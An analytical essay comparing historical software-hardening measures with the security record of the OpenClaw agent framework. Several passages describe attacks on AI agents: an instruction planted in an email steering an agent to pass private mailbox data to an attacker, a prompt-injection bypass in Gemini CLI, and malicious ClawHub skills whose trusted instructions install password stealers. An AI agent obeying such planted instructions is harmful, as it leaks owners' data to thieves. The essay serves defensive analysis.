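Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she publishes it along with a fix, attackers learn of it too, and they break into machines whose owners haven't updated. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there is some probability p that an attacker will find the same flaw independently. The attacker would exploit it in secret for a while, at a cost of C_priv, and the public phase would follow once somebody noticed. Publishing then reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

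p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to exceed 80 percent (1 ÷ 1.25). But p will be tiny if a program has an enormous number of flaws, because two people will rarely find the same one.

Rescorla therefore needed to know whether the supply of undiscovered flaws was running down. He examined the flaws a US government database listed for four operating system releases: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each release had between 39 and 111 flaws. None showed a reliable fall in the rate of discovery as it aged. He then took 1,391 flaws from a wider range of programs and compared those introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000. The rate of discovery clearly fell only for those from 1999. Even on the reading most favourable to patching, half the flaws in a program would still be undiscovered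 after about two and a half years.

A decline could have gone undetected, especially with only 39 flaws to analyze. Rescorla also could not measure how hard people were searching. If more researchers joined the search as flaws became scarcer, the rate of discovery would have stayed level while the software improved. He limited his argument to routine reports of familiar types of flaw, and thought research into new types might well be worthwhile.

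He also set aside the idea that embarrassment pushes companies into writing better software, because he knew of no good data for it. Gates's memo is a fairly clear example of that effect. For OpenClaw, embarrassment may matter more than the arithmetic, because it can prompt changes such as a new default, which can block attacks through flaws nobody has found.

Two years after Rescorla's workshop paper, Ozment and Schechter ran a more careful test in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first and kept a public record of every change to the code. They traced each of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back through old versions to find when it had entered the program. Rescorla had instead relied on the database's lists of affected versions, which often left out the older ones.

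Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in the first version studied. Ozment and Schechter split the seven and a half years into two halves and counted how many of these old flaws were found in each. The number fell from 58 to 28, a statistically significant drop. The decline was slow, however, and half of the old flaws found during the study took at least 2.6 years to find. Using a statistical model, they estimated that reports of old flaws had slowed from about one every 20 days to one every 42, and that about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered at the end. Only this model, of the seven they tried, fitted acceptably, so the estimate of undiscovered flaws is rough.

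Like Rescorla, Ozment and Schechter could not measure how much effort went into finding flaws. Later work suggests this is a serious gap. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and found that the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A falling count may therefore mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them. The OpenBSD study also did not account for severity. During the years it covered, the developers added protections that made many remaining flaws harder to exploit, an improvement that a count of reports does not measure.

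The basic finding has held up over a longer period. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed 263 OpenBSD flaws up to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. In both programs, the number of known flaws per line of code fell over time. New code did not steadily improve, with many flaws in some releases and few in others. The newest releases may look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

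The public-hardening view therefore has evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from programs in which most of the code did not change. After seven and a half years, at least 61 percent of the lines in OpenBSD were unchanged from the first version studied. OpenClaw's code changes much faster. If maintainers fix a flaw in code that they replace three months later, the fix does little for later versions.

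### Walls inside the browser

Google's developers built Chrome on the assumption that flaws would remain. *A new approach to browser security* (2008), published by Chromium, the browser's open-source project, says that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of that size, and that a browser spends most of its time processing material that may be hostile. An agent that reads email and web pages faces much the same risk from the material it processes.

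Browsers already had one important rule, the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port number. A script from one origin may not read the pages or stored data of another, so a recipe page can't read the mail open in the next tab. But in older browsers a single program interpreted web pages, enforced this rule and had access to the owner's files. An attacker who took control of that program through a flaw could ignore the rule and install software on the computer.

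*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes how Chrome divided its work between two parts. The rendering engine interprets web pages inside a sandbox, where it cannot open the owner's files. The browser kernel handles files, the network and saved passwords. The design places as little trust in the engine as possible. When a website supplies a small icon for its tab, for example, the kernel downloads the file but passes it to the sandboxed engine for decoding, because image decoders have a history of flaws. The engine then returns plain pixels to the kernel.

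To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took a year's worth of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and worked out which part of Chrome's design each would have affected. Of the 54 that let an attacker run code, the sandbox would have contained 38, or 70.4 percent. The researchers were working for Google and assessing other companies' browsers, and their estimate assumes that the sandbox itself holds. By that estimate, the sandbox would have limited the damage from those 38 flaws before anyone had reported them, which a patch can't do.

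The design had two large gaps. First, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with the owner's full privileges, because confining them would have broken existing websites. OpenClaw makes a similar concession by treating installed plugins as trusted. Second, the sandbox protected the computer but did not protect websites from one another. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could still read the login cookies of every site the owner used.

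Google closed the second gap on desktop computers in 2018, with a design called site isolation. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a five-year effort in which about 350 people added or changed roughly 450,000 lines of code. Each website now runs in its own process, and the privileged part of the browser keeps track of which process belongs to which site. If the process for a shopping site requests a mail site's cookies, the browser blocks the request and can shut the process down. The design increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13 percent.

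Reis and colleagues had found 94 flaws, reported between 2014 and 2018, that let one site access another's data. Google's developers had been fixing such flaws one at a time, but researchers kept finding more. Site isolation blocks most attacks of this type, whichever flaw they exploit. New reports fell from nine in the six months before the change to two in the six months after. Those numbers are small, and researchers may have stopped looking for such flaws because they had become less valuable. Some instead found ways around site isolation. Still, the sequence fits the redesign view well, because years of patching had not ended the problem.

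Spectre showed a more serious limit to patching. In January 2018 researchers revealed that a script could read other data in its own process by exploiting the way modern processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. The attack didn't depend on a bug in the browser, so browser developers had no faulty code to correct. They made the browser's clocks less precise, which The Hacker News (2021) called a "band-aid". Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze said that running sites in separate processes was the only real protection. Google had begun work on this years earlier for other reasons and could switch it on within months, while Firefox users started to receive it only in 2021. Prompt injection poses a similar difficulty for agents because it also works when the framework's code is correct.

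Google introduced site isolation in stages. It first separated web content from browser extensions, which affected about 1 percent of page loads. Then it let company administrators choose sites to isolate, and these early users reported at least 24 problems. Finally, it turned the feature on for a growing share of users. Phones later got a lighter version for sites that people log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*. Supporters of restriction recommend similar staged access, but Google was limiting who got a new protection, and people kept using the browser throughout.

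### Updates that nobody has to install

None of the worms described above would have spread far if owners had installed patches promptly. Chrome's developers dealt with this by having the browser install updates without asking the owner. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) measured the effect using Google's server logs, which record the version number each browser sends. They counted each browser once a day and calculated the share of active users who had the newest version three weeks after its release. The table gives this share for each browser's best recent release.

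| Browser | How an update arrived | Newest version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Installed itself in the background and took effect at the next restart | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded itself, then asked the user for one click | 85% |
| Safari | Came through the Mac's update service, where the user started it | 53% |
| Opera | Required the user to reinstall the browser, with about ten decisions | 24% |

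The study has some weaknesses. Duebendorfer worked for Google, and the four browsers had different users as well as different update systems. Internet Explorer is missing because it did not report its exact version. Duebendorfer and Frei also counted versions, not break-ins. Still, the gap of 73 percentage points between Chrome and Opera is too wide for differences in users alone to explain. Safari is a useful check because its best share dropped to 33 percent after Apple began to require a recent version of the operating system.

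Firefox was slightly ahead of Chrome for the first few days, probably because it prompted people to restart. Without a prompt, an update that needs a restart may not take effect for weeks.

These results also bear on Rescorla's argument, because quick installation shrinks C_pub, the damage that follows publication. He recommended automatic patching for that reason. The value of finding flaws in public therefore depends partly on how fast the fixes reach people. In *Browser Security*, Reis, Barth and Pizano noted that many people keep running old, vulnerable browsers after a patch comes out. The three relied on the sandbox to limit the harm in the meantime.

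Silent updates take some control away from the owner. In 2009 a Chrome user could not turn them off. Some readers of the researchers' earlier work wrote to say that they avoided updates because updates interrupted them or changed an interface they liked. Silent updates also deliver a bad release to everybody. If OpenClaw had used them in late April, its faulty releases would have reached every owner. A project needs dependable releases before it can reasonably install them without asking.

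### Permissions and languages on phones

Phones added a restriction that desktop computers mostly lacked. Android gives each app its own isolated storage, and an app needs permission to reach the camera, contacts or location. On early versions, the owner saw a list of every permission an app requested and had to accept them all or do without the app. Since Android 6.0, in 2015, apps have had to request permission when they first need it, and the owner can refuse one request and keep the app. Apps written for older versions kept the old list, so this change took years to reach everyone. Android 11, in 2020, added permission for a single use and began to withdraw permissions from apps the owner had not opened for months.

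These permissions control what an app can reach but not what it then does. An app allowed to read contacts and use the internet can send the contacts to anyone. An agent with a token for a mailbox presents the same problem, and it can do more damage because a mailbox holds more than contacts.

Google also switched from C and C++ to Rust, a newer language, for much of Android's new code. In C and C++, programmers must manage memory themselves, and a mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes before the program runs. When Google announced support for Rust in 2021, memory errors accounted for about 70 percent of Android's high-severity flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google turns to Rust to remedy Android vulnerabilities*. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory errors fell below 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities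 for the first time in 2025.

One percentage is a share of high-severity flaws and the other a share of all flaws, so they don't show a fall from 70 to 20 percent. The Hacker News (2025) gives clearer evidence in its counts of memory flaws, which fell by more than three quarters, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. It also quotes Google's finding that Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory flaws per line as Android's C and C++. Part of that gap may exist because the Rust code is newer and attackers have had less time to study it. Google's developers also undid Rust changes only a quarter as often and spent 25 percent less time reviewing them, which weakens the usual objection that safer methods slow a project down.

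Google concentrated on new code and left most of the old code in place. This works because flaws in old code slowly decline as people find and fix them, as Ozment and Schechter measured, while the new code adds few flaws of the same type. Patching and redesign both made Android safer. With patching alone, developers would have had to fix new memory errors in every release.

OpenClaw's developers write mostly in TypeScript, which already prevents most memory errors. Their recurring mistakes are in checking who is connecting and deciding whom to trust, and switching languages would not prevent those.

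### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Site isolation depends on a short definition of a site, which for Chrome is a protocol plus a registered domain name. The browser can check both without interpreting the page's content. The definition lets two addresses under one domain share a process, a compromise Reis and colleagues accepted because a stricter rule could have broken up to 13.4 percent of page loads. But when a script from one site requests another site's private pages, the browser can almost always block the request without upsetting the user.

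People who install an agent want it to carry information across these boundaries. An agent that finds an electricity bill in the mailbox and messages a flatmate on Telegram with half the amount has read private data in one account and used another account to pass it to someone else. A thief who had planted an instruction in an email would want the agent to do the same two things with a different recipient. The tool calls have the same form in both cases, and nothing like a domain name records whether the owner wanted them.

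Browsers do let information pass between sites through narrow channels. A page can send a message to another site if it names the recipient, and Chrome delivers the message only to a process that belongs to that site. The browser should also withhold a stored credit card number until the user indicates that a site may have it. An agent framework could likewise require a named recipient and a deliberate act by the owner for each transfer. The approvals in OpenClaw 2.0 partly do this when the owner is available to give them.

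Browser extensions are the part of this history that most resembles agents, because people install them to work across many sites and browser makers run stores that try to screen them. Extensions also weakened site isolation. Some placed scripts inside web pages, and those scripts could request data from any site the extension had access to, which was often every site. Chrome could not distinguish these requests from those of an attacker who had taken over the page. Google responded by making extensions send such requests from their own process, separate from the page's.

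That remedy works because the hostile page and the extension's privileges can be kept in separate processes. In an agent, the same model reads the hostile email and decides how to use the owner's accounts, so moving the agent into its own process does not separate those two jobs. A framework could have one model without tools read the email and another model act, but the second model would still need some of what the first one read.

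### What worked, how long it took and who could impose it

The years in the table run from the first clear start of each change to when ordinary users had it, or as close to that as the records allow.

| Change | Example | Time taken | Who could impose it | Does OpenClaw have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Security Development Lifecycle | About 2 years, 2002 to 2004 | Gates and Ballmer, over Microsoft's developers | Partly: release sign-offs and tests on every change |
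| Defaults | Firewall on in XP Service Pack 2 | Almost 3 years after XP first included it | Microsoft, through an update | Partly: gateways require authentication, but the sandbox is off |
| Isolation from the computer | Chrome's sandbox | Present at Chrome's launch in 2008 | Google | Yes, but optional |
| Isolation between sites | Site isolation | 5 years of work, to 2018 on desktops | Google | No: one agent can use all the accounts its owner connects |
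| Automatic updates | Chrome's silent updates | Present at launch, and 97% coverage within 3 weeks of a release | Google, with no way for users to refuse | Frequent releases, but coverage depends on owners |
| Permissions | Android's requests at the time of use | About 7 years after the first Android phone | Google, over app developers | Partly: access modes and approvals, with permissive defaults |
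| Safer languages | Rust in Android | About 4 years, 2021 to 2025 | Google, over its own new code | Yes for memory errors, but not for prompt injection |

Each of these changes came from a company that could impose the extra work or inconvenience on its own staff, outside developers or users who had not asked for it. OpenClaw's maintainers can't order thousands of programmers to stop work, and an owner who dislikes a new restriction can run a modified copy. But they control the official version's defaults, which are among the easier changes in the table to make. Microsoft had written XP's firewall years before turning it on for everyone, and OpenClaw's developers could do the same with the sandbox they have already written.

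## Whether the flaws are running out and the fixes reach users

Ozment and Schechter needed seven and a half years of reports to show that OpenBSD's old flaws were becoming scarcer. OpenClaw's record covers less than a year of much faster-changing code, so it can give only a rough answer. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted their 470 advisories into three periods. Dividing each total by the number of days gives these rates:

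| Period (2026) | Days | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |

The rate of advisories nearly tripled in late February and then fell by 57 percent. It probably kept falling, because OpenClaw's own total of 535 at the end of April implies about 65 more advisories in the second half of that month, or 4.3 a day. The daily figure is approximate because the two totals start from different dates.

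As in the OpenBSD study, a falling rate can mean that fewer flaws remain or that fewer people are looking. If 57 percent fewer people had searched after February, the count would have fallen by about as much even if just as many flaws remained.

Public interest in OpenClaw fell. In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) tracked the project's stars on GitHub. It gained about 15,000 a day at the end of January, 6,600 in February, 4,000 for most of March and fewer than 1,000 after 24 March. Most people who star a project never look for flaws in it, so stars are a crude measure of how much people searched for them. But the advisories peaked two to four weeks after the stars did, which is about how long a researcher might need to install the program, find a flaw and wait for a fix.

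The number of advisories also depends on how the maintainers handle reports. They can publish only what they have had time to examine, so the late-February peak may include reports that had waited for weeks. Later, they could cite their written trust model to close more reports as out of scope, which lowers the count without making the software safer.

Steinberger writes that the number of incoming reports "has dropped significantly over the last few months" because of the hardening, but he gives no monthly figures. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, a summary of one of his talks, allows a partial check. It gives 1,142 reports and 469 published advisories, a total that the Texas researchers' count reached in mid-April. By 30 April there were 1,309 reports. About 167 therefore arrived in the second half of April, or 11 a day, which is only slightly below the average of 12 a day since 10 January. The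 summary gives an average of 16.6 a day, which must assume a later starting date, and against that figure the fall is about a third. Steinberger may also be comparing with the February peak, or describing a decline that came mostly after April.

### Where the advisories fell and where they did not

The total doesn't show the large differences between parts of the program. Suwansathit and colleagues also compared their full collection with a February snapshot of 190 advisories, which shows what the next 280 were about.

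| Part of the system | First 190 | Next 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 81 (28.9%) |
| Chat channels | 35 (18.4%) | 84 (30.0%) |
| Checks on shell commands | 46 (24.2%) | 31 (11.1%) |
| Handing tool calls to tools | 40 (21.1%) | 29 (10.4%) |
| Sandbox containers | 17 (8.9%) | 22 (7.9%) |
| Plugins and skills | 7 (3.7%) | 21 (7.5%) |
| Text the model receives | 5 (2.6%) | 6 (2.1%) |
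| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 0 | 6 (2.1%) |

At the late-February rate, the collection would have reached 190 advisories around the 26th. On that assumption, advisories about shell commands fell from 1.7 a day to about 0.6, and those about handing over tool calls fell almost as steeply. Gateway advisories rose slightly, from 1.5 a day to 1.7, and chat-channel advisories rose from 1.3 to about 1.8. The decline in shell-command flaws is consistent with the public-hardening view, although researchers may simply have moved on to easier targets. Gateway and channel flaws showed no sign of running out before mid-April.

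The rise in channel flaws is likely due to OpenClaw having fifteen adapters with separately written sender checks. Anyone who read an advisory about one adapter knew what to look for in the other fourteen. Each fix therefore leads to more reports for a while, and a rising count can mean that people are fixing a whole group of related mistakes.

Rescorla's argument about patching depended on how often two people find the same flaw. If they often do, few flaws are left. Fort's list of credits gives a rough measure of this rate for the first two weeks of February. The 73 advisories carried 75 credits, so at most two of them, or under 3 percent, had a second independent finder. That would suggest many flaws were still undiscovered at the time. The true rate of rediscovery was probably higher, because maintainers often close a duplicate report without crediting its author, and nobody can rediscover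 a flaw after it has been fixed. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for later advisories, though it would be a better guide to the remaining flaws than the daily totals are.

CVE counts are a worse guide to the trend. According to Li and colleagues, public trackers listed just over 100 OpenClaw advisories and ten or more CVEs by April, while the Texas team had collected 470 advisories. Li and colleagues also place the peak of disclosure between 18 and 21 March, when nine tracker entries appeared, but in the Texas count the peak came a month earlier. A record from GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, shows how the difference can arise. The security company VulnCheck published that CVE on 21 March, roughly four weeks after OpenClaw's developers had fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.22. A wave of new CVEs can therefore result from late cataloguing of flaws that were already fixed.

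### The September audit

An audit by paid specialists avoids some of these problems because the search doesn't depend on who happens to be interested. In the Patch the Planet audit of OpenClaw, Trail of Bits engineers searched for flaws using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and checked the results themselves. ClawBeat's AI-written summary of OpenClaw's report, dated 21 September 2026, lists two of the 24 confirmed flaws as high severity, 16 as medium and six as low.

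In February, about two thirds of the credits Fort tallied were for flaws rated high or critical, compared with two of 24 in the audit. Some of that difference may come from stricter grading, since maintainers had learned by the time of the audit to resist alarming scores. An audit also records minor flaws that a researcher seeking credit might not bother to report. Still, a fall from two thirds to a twelfth is hard to explain by grading alone. The most dangerous of the easily found flaws were probably gone by the time of the audit.

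The kinds of flaw had changed less. ClawBeat lists three that recurred:

- Permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent handled a request in several steps, so a later step could run with more authority than the person who asked for it had.
- The software had several internal names for the same thing, and a rule that recognised one name could miss another.
- The software checked one thing and then acted on something else, as it had in two of the Claw Chain flaws in April.

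The confusion over names also resembles the way the chat adapters identified people by names they could change. Trail of Bits found another problem, with long-running agents. If an owner withdraws a colleague's access while the agent is halfway through that colleague's task, the software has to check permission again before it continues, not just at the start. Any framework with long-running tasks needs this repeated check, though a program that answers one request at a time mostly does not.

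In versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, OpenClaw's developers fixed all the findings they considered actionable. The audit is the best single piece of evidence that OpenClaw has become safer, but OpenAI, which runs the programme, and Steinberger, whom it employs, both benefit from a good result. The count of 24 also covers only what one team found in a limited time, not every flaw that existed.

The curl project suggests how large the gap between those numbers can be. In September, AISLE, Fort's company, said it had found six new CVEs there after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs across 19 established projects in the first week of Patch the Planet. Better tools find more flaws in old code, so a lull in reports over a few months mainly shows that the current tools have found what they can.

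### How much AI found

AISLE's automated system found 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published flaws in about two weeks. One was critical, nine were high severity and five moderate. The worst, rated 9.4 out of 10, let an anonymous caller get past the list of people allowed to phone the agent and then use its tools. In most of the others, OpenClaw also failed to correctly check whether someone had permission to reach the agent or make it act.

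The 21 percent share is a minimum for AI's part in the work, because an account named aether-ai-agent has another four credits and many human researchers presumably used language models without mentioning it. Fort acknowledges that OpenClaw was a much easier target than AISLE's usual ones, such as OpenSSL, which experts had spent decades examining. Attackers can work at the same speed, so a flaw that an AI system can find in an afternoon is unlikely to stay secret for long.

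### Whether AI-written fixes hold

AISLE's system also helped fix the flaws it found. OpenClaw's maintainers have Codex Security for this, and many of their contributors depend on AI to write code. Koc told GitHub that a good proportion of the accepted first-time contributions came from people who aren't developers, who used an agent to write the change and worked with maintainers to finish it. The maintainers say agents save time but make the result harder to approve. In August 2026 a dispute began over how often such fixes work.

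In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, from the new security research team at password manager company 1Password, tested two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, on six serious flaws in open-source software. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May, too recently for the models to have learned the official fixes during training. Each official fix required significant changes in several files, functions or code paths. They included flaws in the Linux kernel and Chrome. The flaw closest to OpenClaw was in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, where prompt injection could get past a trust check.

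The models worked under three conditions: one attempt, several attempts with a program checking each result, or freedom to explore the code. For each flaw, the researchers also wrote nine prompts that varied in style and accuracy. Some gave a wrong cause or recommended a wrong repair. Twenty runs of each combination produced 540 patches per model for each flaw, and 6,480 in all. The researchers excluded 400 runs in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix. Both models then graded each remaining patch, including their own, and the researchers averaged the grades.

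1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but altered unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent with accurate information about the flaw and its repair, and fell to 15 percent with wrong information. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known way of reaching the dangerous code but left that code in place. OpenClaw's old denylist of protected settings had the same weakness.

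Trail of Bits replied in September that the benchmark "misrepresents AI patching" and offered its own data on human and AI patches from consulting work and Patch the Planet. Wheeler summarises the objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and the models used their default reasoning settings instead of the highest. After leaving out patches that seemed to copy the official fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067, or 86 percent, stopped the attack supplied with the flaw.

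The 86 percent and 26 percent figures measure different things. A patch can stop the one attack that the tester tries and still leave another way in, and Trail of Bits acknowledges that 86 percent is far too high an estimate of the rate of full repair. The 26 percent figure depends on how many misleading prompts 1Password included. Including some is fair, because maintainers do receive reports that misidentify the cause of a flaw, but nobody knows whether they receive them in the proportion that 1Password used. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 31 percent figure, but the complaint about default settings still does.

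The grading also had faults. The automated grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9 percent of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile review that relies mostly on the paper's own later pages. In the Linux case, the official fix given to the graders contained a small error that the kernel's maintainers corrected soon after. The models repeated the error in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders flagged it in 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the reported share of patches that introduced a new flaw from 4.5 percent to about 8 percent. In the Chrome case, the graders also passed many patches that only moved the flaw elsewhere.

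These mistakes made the models look better than they were, while the misleading prompts and default settings made them look worse. The study's problems alone therefore don't show that 26 percent is too low. A more serious gap is that the study didn't compare the models with people. flyingpenguin points out that in the two cases where the paper allows a check, the first human fix was defective too, though two cases prove little.

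Everyone in the argument had some stake in it. 1Password was introducing its new team. Trail of Bits was working with OpenAI to produce AI-assisted patches, and the paper had criticised two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that all three of the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. Hussain's complaints are mostly about scholarship, such as the paper's claim that there was "very little prior work" on the subject, and they damage the paper's reputation more than they undermine its numbers.

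1Password has since changed how it presents its hypothesis. In the September copy of the paper, it predicted that AI would fail, or add new flaws, more than 30 percent of the time. The company's web page, which mentions updates on 26 October, gives the hypothesis as a success rate above 67 percent. This makes the result look more surprising on the web page, where the company expects the models to do well, than in the paper, where it expects trouble. The company also now accepts that its constraints may have limited what the models could do.

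A separate benchmark, PatchBench, gives a more useful estimate. According to Wheeler, it guards against memorised fixes and checks that a patch removes the flaw itself and that the program still works. AI agents succeeded about half the time. The best agent solved 59 percent of the 213 tasks, and 67 were not solved by any agent. The flaws were in C and C++ programs, whereas OpenClaw is mostly TypeScript, so the success rate may not apply to it.

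Many OpenClaw flaws are easier to fix than the ones 1Password chose for its test. The chat adapters mostly needed one comparison deleted, and Wheeler thinks AI is especially good at small, local changes once someone has explained what needs fixing. Flaws that involve several parts of the program are more like the ones in 1Password's test, and the Texas researchers worried about them most.

An attempt at a patch, with automatic checking, cost 1Password only $2 to $3. But Mierczuk and colleagues argue that to be sure of a complicated patch, a reviewer must understand the code about as well as someone who could have written the fix unaided. A large supply of doubtful patches could therefore slow repairs at OpenClaw, where reviewers' time was already short. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running the software instead of just reading the code, and to leave the final decision to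 experts. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes an automatic check of this kind, which compiles each patched program, runs the project's existing tests and repeats the input that caused the crash. This catches patches that plainly fail, but it may miss a flaw that some other input can still reach.

### Counts of exposed installations

A fix protects only the owners who install it. The most quoted figures about owners count OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet can reach. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January, and about two weeks later Fort cited more than 42,000. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog essay, gives more than 135,000. Totals of 245,000 and 500,000 have also circulated. Scans differ too much in what they count for these figures to show that exposure grew more than twentyfold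 while the developers were hardening the program.

A scanner contacts a huge number of internet addresses and checks the replies for signs of OpenClaw, such as the title of its control page. A strict test misses installations whose owners have altered the page, while a loose one can include related programs and decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

The length of the scan matters just as much. Unlike a single-day count, a total collected over months includes machines that their owners have long since switched off. It may also count one machine several times, since home connections and rented servers often change address. Adding the results of two search engines double-counts every machine that both found. A figure for "instances" may also include copies that nobody outside can reach. Two teams could easily report counts that differ by a factor of several without either making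 a mistake.

An exposed installation isn't necessarily unsafe either. Updated gateways have required authentication since 30 January, so a scanner that reaches one should be refused access. Fort repeated a claim that 93 percent of the 42,000 were open to attack through their default configuration. That is hard to reconcile with an ordinary installation, which is closed to other machines by default, though container images and badly configured proxies may account for many of them.

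ClawBeat describes the 135,000 exposed installations it reports as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, which confuses exposure with a separate problem. The flaw threatened hidden gateways as well as exposed ones, but only on versions older than 2026.1.29. Counting the affected installations would require knowing which version each one was running, and neither Fort's total nor ClawBeat's is broken down by version.

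The number of users was growing at the same time. If exposed gateways double while installations quadruple, the typical owner has become more careful, although attackers still have twice as many targets. Without a reliable count of installations, there is no way to tell whether this happened.

### How a fix reaches an owner

There appear to be no public figures for OpenClaw like those Duebendorfer and Frei had for browsers, so the best available evidence is how its updates work.

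OpenClaw's *Release channels* describes four update channels. The "stable" channel suits most owners, and its releases usually go through "beta" first. The "dev" channel follows the newest code and is unsuitable for an important gateway. The "extended-stable" channel changes less often and receives selected fixes.

The program can install stable releases automatically. In the example settings from OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, the updater waits six hours after a release and then installs it at some point in the next twelve hours. The guide's instructions include turning this on in the settings file, so it is probably off by default. An owner who had used those settings in April would have received the Claw Chain fixes within about 18 hours of their release, more than three weeks before Cyera's public announcement.

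The delay gives the project a few hours to withdraw a bad release, and staggering the installations keeps it from reaching everyone at once. These measures would have helped only slightly with the faulty plugin releases of late April, which continued for several days. An owner who had to repair a gateway that week had a good reason to turn off automatic updates.

OpenClaw offers extended-stable releases for people who want fixes without constant change. The developers take a version that has been in use for a while and add security and reliability fixes from later versions (backporting). According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, the first of these releases, 2026.6.33, was based on version 2026.6.11. A new line starts every month, and each line is supported until the next one starts, for at least one month.

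ClawBeat labels version 2026.7.33, which contains the audit fixes, as long-term support. Judging by its number, though, it is an extended-stable release, which OpenClaw describes as a step towards long-term support. A company that installs it and plans to leave it alone for a year may be running an unsupported version a month later.

The extended-stable channel, which is meant for critical work, also never installs updates automatically. It can notify an owner of a new release, but someone has to remember to run the update. A company with an administrator may prefer this, since it can test each release first. But someone who chose the channel at home because it sounded safer could get fixes later than on the ordinary channel.

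Backporting takes skilled work too, because a fix written for the newest code may not fit an older version. Trail of Bits uses Codex to cut the time per fix from days to hours, and human reviewers check the result. This is probably a better use for AI than inventing a repair, since the model only has to adapt a correct fix that already exists.

Plugins can also fall behind. Updating OpenClaw normally also updates the plugins installed from its usual sources, unless the owner has pinned a plugin to a particular version. Owners do this to stop an update from breaking something they rely on, but it can also keep an old flaw in place. As the developers move more functions out of the core, more of the flaws and their fixes will be in plugins, so owners will be less able to tell from OpenClaw's version number whether they are protected.

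Copies of OpenClaw that other people have modified are even harder to reach with fixes. Li and colleagues classified more than 50 derivatives. A derivative that shares OpenClaw's code may share its flaws, but its maintainer has to notice each advisory and apply the fix. A vulnerability scanner that searches for OpenClaw by name and version may not recognise the derivative.

Li and colleagues found that people who make derivatives mostly change how the program handles security, how it runs tasks and where it is deployed. Many presumably wanted something safer than the original. But OpenClaw's advisories are concentrated in much the same areas, so the more a derivative improves the code in those areas, the less likely an official patch is to fit.

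## Whether screening keeps malicious skills out of the marketplace

Even a fully updated copy of OpenClaw runs whatever skills its owner installs, so the owner's safety also depends on ClawHub. A skill is riskier than most add-ons because the model treats the skill's instructions as trusted and any code in the skill can use the agent's access.

A skill can also do harm without containing a program. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found code files in only about 10 percent of the 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May. The rest worked mainly through written instructions, which ordinary antivirus software was not built to judge. A request for powerful access doesn't show that a skill is malicious either, because most honest skills need some such access to be useful. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) detected signs of at least one sensitive capability,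 such as running commands or using the network, in 85 percent of the skills they could read.

According to Snyk (2026), which sells tools for finding software flaws, publishing a skill on ClawHub in early February required an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account. Nobody at ClawHub reviewed the skill first.

### What the early audits counted

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked every finding himself. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of them, or 11.9 percent, were malicious. Most were disguised as popular tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube summariser, with instructions to install another program first. That program stole passwords and other data.

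Of the 341 skills, 335 apparently belonged to a single campaign, so one group could easily flood the marketplace, and the total doesn't indicate how many criminals were using it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi counted only 824 out of more than 10,700 skills on 16 February, so the two teams must have counted differently. The malicious share in Koi's count had fallen to at most 7.7 percent, although the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, because the number of other skills had grown even faster.

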